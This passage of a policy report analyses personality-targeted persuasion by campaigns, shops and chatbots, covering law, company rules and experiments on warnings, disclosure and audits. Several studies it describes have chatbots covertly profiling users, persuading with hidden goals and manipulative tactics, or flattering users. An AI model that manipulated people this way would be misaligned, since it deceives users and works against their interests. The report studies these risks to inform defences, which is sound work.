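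Anthropic used to forbid campaign material in general. In September 2025 it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive voters, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. A political party may therefore ask Anthropic's model, Claude, for a speech about burglary, but not for one aimed at anxious voters. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should also not manipulate users against their own interests, even if the business that deploys it wants this. These principles would apply to the alarm seller's chatbot if it ran on Claude.

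Google and Meta rely more on advertising rules. Since 2020, Google has let election advertisers in the United States target people only by age, sex, postcode and the content of the page. Both companies restrict targeting based on health. Meta also forbids advertisements that state or imply that the reader has certain personal attributes, such as a mental health condition. This rule mainly stops advertisers from revealing that they have profiled someone. The shop couldn't write "Does your anxiety keep you awake?", but it could write "Sleep soundly tonight" and choose the audience through seemingly unrelated interests.

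OpenAI said in January 2026 that advertisements in ChatGPT would not influence its answers or appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics. That should keep an advertisement for an alarm out of a conversation about insomnia, but not necessarily out of a later conversation about home repairs.

These rules depend on enforcement. When Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues tested models in 2024, before the latest policies, the models completed most requests to tailor an argument to a personality. A party can also run an openly available model on its own computers, where no company sees the instructions.

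Companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they test for severe risks, hardly apply to such advertisements. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and Model Spec. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

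By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Gemini 3 Pro, released two months later, did not reach it, and a tailored alarm advertisement would fall far below it.

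The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI partly reverses OpenAI's decision. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most advanced models for harmful manipulation, which explicitly includes personalised targeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

### The three cases compared

The table applies to truthful messages read by adults. "Company rules" means the policies described above, which vary by company.

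| Case | Rules | Data | Delivery | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | EU | Must come from the voter, with explicit consent; no sensitive data | Must explain the targeting | Banned only if manipulative and significantly harmful |
| | UK | Needs a legal basis; voters can object | Consent for most emails and texts; must name the promoter | Almost no limits |
| | US | Almost no limits | Consent for calls with AI voices | Strongly protected by the First Amendment |
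| | Company rules | OpenAI forbids profiling by personal traits | No political advertising on Meta or Google in the EU; limited targeting on Google in the US | OpenAI and Anthropic forbid manipulative or targeted appeals |
| Shop | EU | Probably needs consent; customers can object | Platforms may not use sensitive data | Must not exploit a serious misfortune |
| | UK | Needs a legal basis; customers can object | Consent for some emails and texts | Must not cause unjustified fear |
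| | US | Rights to see data and limit its sale in some states | Opt-outs in some states, mostly not from a shop's own marketing | Must not be deceptive or unfair |
| | Company rules | OpenAI forbids profiling by personal traits | Meta and Google restrict targeting by health | Meta forbids mentioning certain personal attributes |
| Chatbot | EU | Probably needs consent; users can object | Must reveal that it is an AI and is selling something | Banned if manipulative and significantly harmful; must not exploit a serious misfortune |
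| | UK | Needs a legal basis; users can object | Must reveal that it is selling something | Must not take unfair advantage of vulnerable users |
| | US | Rights to see data and limit its sale in some states | Must not pose as a person to make a sale in California | Utah forbids tailored advertisements in mental health chatbots |
| | Company rules | OpenAI forbids profiling by personal traits | No advertisements near sensitive conversations in ChatGPT | Anthropic forbids manipulating users against their interests |

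## What further measures are possible, and how well would they work?

No further measure would reliably stop a determined campaign from tailoring messages to personality. This takes only some personal data, a language model and a way to reach people, and anyone can run a good enough model on their own computer. But some measures would make tailoring rarer or easier to detect, and a few would also limit stronger kinds of persuasion by chatbots.

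### Barring the use of inferred traits

The most direct measure would add personality to the data that the law treats as sensitive, whether a score comes from a questionnaire or from a model's guess. In the EU, this would end the uncertainty over whether a neuroticism score counts as health data. A stricter version would ban the use of personality scores for political or commercial persuasion, even with the person's consent. Both versions would require new legislation, which data protection authorities would enforce.

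A ban on using personality scores would work best against organisations that keep records. Kogan's contract with SCL promised scores for people in 11 states, and a company could hardly sign such a contract openly if using the scores were illegal. A more careful campaign could avoid calculating scores by advertising to followers of pages that tend to attract extraverts, or by letting the platform's delivery system match each version of an advert to the people who respond to it. To cover these methods, the law would have to apply to all data that can indicate a trait, and nearly any taste can weakly indicate one. Enforcing such a law consistently would restrict interest-based advertising in general.

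A ban's effect on health campaigns would depend on how it defines targeting. Health services tailor leaflets to people's beliefs about smoking and their readiness to quit, which has a small effect on behaviour. A ban on using "psychological characteristics" would cover those leaflets, but a ban on using personality traits would not. Health campaigns would probably lose little from a ban limited to personality traits, since Hofer and colleagues found no benefit from adding personality scores to messages about exercise.

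A ban on personality-based targeting would prevent little persuasion if tailoring wins over only about 100 people in a million. Privacy is the better argument for a ban. Someone who has never told anyone how much they worry may not want a shop to infer it, even if the shop's advertisement fails.

### Disclosure and warnings

Researchers have tested disclosure more than any other measure, and the results depend heavily on what the notice reveals.

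Simchon and colleagues proposed software that would alert people to microtargeted campaign messages. Bernard (2024), in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*, presumed that email services and advertising platforms would have to run the software, and thought it optimistic to expect that they would. Carrella and colleagues tested whether such alerts would help. Each participant rated 15 real political advertisements, ten that suited the participant's level of openness and five that did not. Five of the ten suited advertisements came with a pop-up warning that stayed on the screen until the participant closed it.

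| Study | People | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit with warning | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 | 37% |

The ratings are on a five-point scale of perceived persuasiveness. The warning had a statistically significant effect only in the last study, and only just. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings made no practical difference, because they could rule out an effect larger than 0.126 points in each study. But the advantage of the well-fitting advertisements was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so an effect of 0.126 would remove more than half of it. The warnings may have done nothing or may have removed a fair part of the advantage, but they probably did not remove all of it.

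A real warning system would also raise many false alarms, because it could detect that a text suits a reader but not that anybody had tailored it. Suppose one advertisement in 100 is tailored, and the system flags all of those and 5% of the rest. Only about one warning in six would then be correct. In the first study, a warning could appear on government advice about COVID-19, so the researchers left such advertisements out of the later studies.

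*Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2018) found that telling people why they are seeing an advertisement can make it less effective. The researchers first asked 149 people how acceptable they found 30 ways in which Facebook might use personal data for advertising. People disliked the use of data from other websites (3.05 out of 7) and of traits the company had inferred (3.11). They were more tolerant of the use of data from Facebook itself (4.58) and of facts that users had stated (4.08). In two experiments, the researchers then showed people an advertisement with or without a notice explaining why they were seeing it.

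| Advertisement | People | Notice | Interest, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | 449 | None | 3.87 |
| | | Based on clicks on this website | 3.56 |
| | | Based on clicks on another website | 2.83 |
| Art gallery | 348 | None | 2.96 |
| | | Based on what you stated | 3.10 |
| | | Based on what we inferred | 2.52 |

Both unwelcome notices reduced interest significantly compared with no notice, and neither of the acceptable ones did.

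These findings contradict those of Carrella and colleagues less than they seem to. Within each of Kim's experiments, everyone saw the same advertisement, so the notice made people less interested in what the company was selling rather than cancelling out a benefit of tailoring. The pop-ups, by contrast, told readers that a text "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you", which some may have taken as a recommendation.

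The source of the data differed too. Carrella's participants knew that the researchers had used their answers to an earlier survey, which is close to what Kim's participants accepted. Third, Carrella's participants all saw advertisements with and without warnings, and in the last two studies they had read about microtargeting beforehand. This may have made them warier of every advertisement, including those without warnings, which would hide part of the pop-ups' effect.

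Together, the experiments suggest that a notice should say what the sender inferred and where the data came from. But a company that can choose its own wording has an incentive to mention only the parts people find acceptable. In field tests on a loyalty programme's website, where people trusted the company, Kim and colleagues found that disclosing acceptable uses of data made advertisements more effective.

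### What should a chatbot have to disclose?

Labeling a message as AI-generated has almost no effect on how persuasive it is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans who read arguments about public policy. Nearly 95% of those told by a label who wrote the message believed it, but their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who saw no label.

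*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared this kind of label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with GPT-5.6 Terra, which had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. Participants saw either no notice, a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, or that label along with the chatbot's instructions.

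| Notice | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label had no effect because at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without it. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect, with an estimated reduction on all 60 policies. This disclosure also led participants to argue back more and to support stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

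The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. Participants learned the chatbot's goal, how it would argue and that it had been told to conceal its purpose. The instruction to conceal may have annoyed them most. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose, so its notice might have less effect. The effect could also fade as people get used to such notices.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings about the flattery made the chatbot seem less objective but had little effect on whether people accepted its advice. Warnings may help more when they identify someone who wants to change the reader's mind than when they describe a general fault in the chatbot.

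Disclosing intent would be easy to implement, since the company that deploys the chatbot already has the instructions. However, it would reduce the influence of those who comply, such as a health service using a chatbot to encourage vaccination, while covert operations would ignore the rule. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because a company could otherwise describe its purpose misleadingly.

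### Can people learn to recognise tailoring?

Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tried to help people notice when a message suits their personality. They showed 284 British women the ten advertisements from the 2017 Facebook beauty campaign and asked which were aimed at people like them. Half the women had first filled in an eight-question extraversion questionnaire and learned how they compared with others. This group was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the other half, who had received feedback on an unrelated trait. Guessing would give 50%.

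Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers defined a correct answer. An advertisement for extraverts counted as aimed at a woman if she scored above the midpoint on the questionnaire, and the feedback told her whether she did. She then only had to see whether the advertisement was lively or quiet. A second experiment, with 544 people, left out the feedback. Those who filled in the extraversion questionnaire were right 83% of the time, compared with 72% for those who only read a description of extraversion. Reading that description helped no more than reading one of an unrelated trait, so it seems people have to think about themselves.

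The experiments didn't test whether recognising a tailored message makes it less persuasive. A resident may recognise that the quiet library notice was written for people like her and still want a quiet evening there. The participants also knew to look for tailoring, and the slogans were easy to tell apart ("Love the spotlight" was one for extraverts). A model can write less obvious versions, and a campaign could switch to a trait that the training didn't cover.

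Still, schools, libraries and consumer groups could offer the training without any platform's cooperation, and it would take each person a few minutes. They would have to make sure that the questionnaire did not store the answers, because a free online personality test is also a convenient way to collect the data that a psychographic campaign needs.

### Duties on AI developers

A developer could train its models to refuse to write persuasive messages for a personality type. This is difficult because the request can look innocent. A copywriter could ask for one lively and one calm version of an advertisement, without mentioning readers, and match them to personality types later. A model that refused every request involving personality would also be less useful, because it could not, for example, help someone explain a medical diagnosis to an anxious father.

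Developers could also test models for manipulation before release. The largest published example is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered questions about public policy, money or health. Some talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, and others to a model with only the hidden goal. A comparison group read information cards.

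The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied between subjects and countries. Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make it more successful, so a developer can't measure the danger by counting tactics in transcripts. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models' rankings for manipulation on one task did not carry over to others. Passing a few tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in uses that the developer didn't test.

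Tests of this size would also miss the effect of tailoring. If participants were split evenly, each of the nine studies had about 370 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 4 points on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 20. Personal information added only 0.43 points in the large British experiments. Studies like these nine are better suited to finding a model that is dangerously persuasive in general. Outsiders also have to trust the developer's reading of the results. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the company's framework relies on internal judgment, with little external accountability.

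Limits on memory would make it harder for an assistant to build up a profile of its user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot either kept no memory between sessions or had summaries of the person's earlier conversations or of a long questionnaire about their life and psychology. Repeated use, with or without personalisation, accounted for most of the change in how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The chatbot was not trying to sell anything, so the study doesn't measure persuasion, but it suggests that people may come to trust an assistant even if it keeps no memory of earlier conversations.

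An assistant can also learn about someone within a single conversation, as the GPT-4 chatbot did when it covertly assessed personality in 15 messages. Restricting how a company may use the information would therefore make more sense than restricting how long it may keep it. For example, an assistant could remember that a user sleeps badly and use that fact to answer her questions, but not to choose or write advertisements. This would preserve most of what people like about memory.

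These duties do little about openly released models. Anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing requests and attach whatever memory they like. Bernard pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI's rules against campaign tools did not stop people from using another company's model. Restricting future releases would come too late, since even GPT-3 wrote advertisements with a measurable matching effect. For open models, the duties would have to fall on whoever sends or delivers the messages.

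### Archives and audits

If every reader can get a different text, journalists and political opponents can't check what a campaign is saying. A party could promise one voter more policing and another less. An archive would reveal such contradictions if campaigns had to deposit every version they sent, the criteria for choosing who got it, and the instructions they gave the model. Platforms could collect this material automatically for advertisements, but campaigns would have to file their own emails and chatbot conversations.

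A million messages of 200 words take up little more than a gigabyte, so storage would not be a problem. Nobody could read them all, but an auditor could read a random sample. If one version in 1,000 contained a false promise, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such version. A model could search the rest for contradictions.

The archive could endanger privacy, because a record that someone received the message for anxious people suggests that the person is anxious. It should therefore store the selection criteria separately from names, and give only approved researchers access to the details.

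Campaigns could evade an archive by leaving versions out or describing their criteria vaguely. For example, "custom audience" could mean a list of party members or a list of people with high neuroticism scores. Auditors would need the power to inspect the underlying files, much as the ICO examined SCL's computers. They could also create test accounts with different personalities and compare what an assistant told each one. These methods wouldn't catch covert operations, whose operators have no reason to register.

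*Mitigating the Risks of Political Microtargeting*, a 2024 report by Kröger, Errenst and colleagues for the German development agency GIZ, recommends strong transparency obligations as a minimum but warns against relying on transparency or consumer education alone. Unlike a notice to readers, an archive can work even if most readers ignore it. It could also supply the evidence that research on personality lacks, if campaigns had to send a generic message to a random share of their audience and record the results.

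### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would let an AI company use what its assistant knows about a person to help that person, but not to steer them towards a product or opinion because someone else benefits. The same principle forbids a lawyer to use what they learn about a client to enrich someone else at the client's expense.

Such a duty would cover slow influence that can't be seen in any single message. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that adapt to each user, but concedes that they could gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. The assistant would then seem to be serving wishes that it had helped create.

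Legislators would have to define the duty to act in the user's interest, and courts or a consumer regulator would enforce it. An auditor could run the same conversation twice, once with a paying advertiser and once without, and check whether the recommendation changed. Companies would probably argue that a sponsored product was in the user's interest, so the duty would work better if they had to prove it. The duty would also reduce the advertising income that helps pay for free assistants.

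A duty of loyalty is hard to define when a user's wishes and interests conflict. A user who wants to stop smoking may welcome pressure from an assistant one day and resent it a few days later. A sensible duty would forbid the assistant from serving a third party's interests against the user's, and otherwise leave it to follow the user's instructions.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, addresses some of the same problems and would replace the main EU law on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal contains nearly twenty new obligations, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states have taken a position yet.

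Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the proposed Digital Fairness Act's bans on manipulative design and its attention to AI agents that act on people's behalf, but argues that it still leaves too much for users to do. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say further study is needed to establish whether it protects consumers well enough from AI agents and personalised prices. The proposal covers dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not regulate a political party's appeal for votes.

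### What does the public accept?

Most people dislike political targeting, but how much depends on the question asked. In *Citizens' Acceptance of Data-Driven Political Campaigning*, Vliegenthart, Vrielink and colleagues (2024) surveyed 14,390 people in 25 countries. Each person read three descriptions of a targeted political advertisement and rated how acceptable each one was. The average rating was 3.24 out of 7, a little below the midpoint.

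Targeting based on detailed personal data lowered the rating by only 0.07 points. An advertisement from a party the person liked scored 0.20 points higher than one from a party they disliked, so people seem to judge the sender more than the method. But the comparison of targeting methods was weak, because the "general" version also used people's activity on social media. None of the descriptions mentioned personality.

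In *Are Certain Types of Microtargeting More Acceptable?*, Bon, Dommett and colleagues (2024) asked people how acceptable it was for campaigns to target them using different kinds of data. The table shows how many found each kind fairly or very acceptable.

| Data | United States | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political views | 77.5% | 71.1% | 66.8% |
| Age | 66.4% | 65.2% | 63.4% |
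| Personality profile | 49.6% | 44.1% | 28.5% |
| Sexual orientation | 39.4% | 26.6% | 21.2% |

The Dutch figures are less comparable because respondents there answered questions only about the kinds of data they already believed campaigns used. All the figures exclude people who answered "don't know".

EU law treats political views as sensitive but not personality, yet people in all three countries were much more willing to let campaigns use their political views than their personality. Bon and colleagues use their results to argue against a blanket ban on microtargeting. They add that ethnic minorities in the United States and people from migrant backgrounds in Germany were often more accepting of microtargeting, and that a ban could make it harder to mobilise them. The same results give some support to a narrow ban on personality profiles, since at least half the people with an opinion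 in each country objected to their use.

Older survey questions drew more opposition. In a 2012 survey cited by Bon and colleagues, 86% of Americans did not want campaigns to tailor advertisements to their interests. People may object to targeting in general but accept targeting based on many of the facts that campaigns actually use.

### Objections to regulation

Adapting a message to its audience is an ordinary part of free speech. Candidates talk to parents about schools and to retired people about pensions, and a law against writing differently for different people would forbid that too. Restrictions on data and delivery interfere less with what people may say, although the US Supreme Court's decision on prescription records shows that courts can strike down even these. A duty to disclose also burdens speech, particularly if the notice makes people distrust the speaker. Kröger and colleagues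 advise governments to weigh these threats to free speech carefully, and note how difficult it is to define a political advertisement. A narrow definition is easy to evade, and a broad one could include a charity's appeal.

It is also hard to say where adapting a message ends and manipulation begins. The same true sentence about burglary may inform one reader and panic another, so a regulator can't judge from the text alone. One useful test is whether the sender would be willing to tell the reader why they got that version. The library could easily say, "We thought you might like a quiet evening," but the alarm company would be less willing to say, "You seem easily frightened." The test isn't perfect, because some embarrassing reasons are harmless, but it helps identify cases that deserve a closer look.

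The most serious objection to rules on tailoring is that they would leave the stronger means of persuasion untouched. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points using the same instructions for everyone who discussed a given policy. If personal information adds less than half a point, even a perfectly enforced ban on using it would leave nearly all of that effect in place. This is a good argument against presenting such a ban as protection for elections, though not against protecting people's privacy.

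### Which measures depend on tailoring being effective?

Some of the measures make sense only if tailoring persuades people, while others would be worth considering even if it had no effect at all:

| Measure | Reason to adopt it if tailoring has no effect | Would it limit untailored persuasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Barring inferred traits | Privacy | No |
| Warnings about tailoring | People may want to know | Hardly |
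| Disclosure of intent | Honesty about the sender's aims | Yes |
| Training in recognising tailoring | Little | No |
| Refusing trait-based requests | Little | No |
| Testing for manipulation | Other kinds of manipulation | Yes, if developers act on the results |
| Limits on the use of memory | Privacy | Slightly |
| Archives and audits | Exposing false or contradictory promises | Partly |
| Duty of loyalty | Preventing misuse of users' trust | Yes, by assistants |

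Targeting can violate privacy and autonomy even when matching a message to someone's personality does little to persuade them. A company that infers someone's anxieties without asking intrudes on that person's privacy even if its advertisement fails. In their study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues similarly distinguish a harmful process from a harmful outcome, because an attempt to bypass someone's judgment wrongs that person whether or not it works.

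These arguments still have to be weighed against the drawbacks of a rule, and they are stronger in some cases than in others. Guessing that a customer is outgoing to choose a livelier picture is a smaller intrusion than using a confided fear to make a sale. A rule based on privacy would have to specify which inferences matter, while one based on loyalty would need to define whose interests the assistant serves. Neither would require regulators to prove that a particular message had changed somebody's mind, which they would struggle to do.
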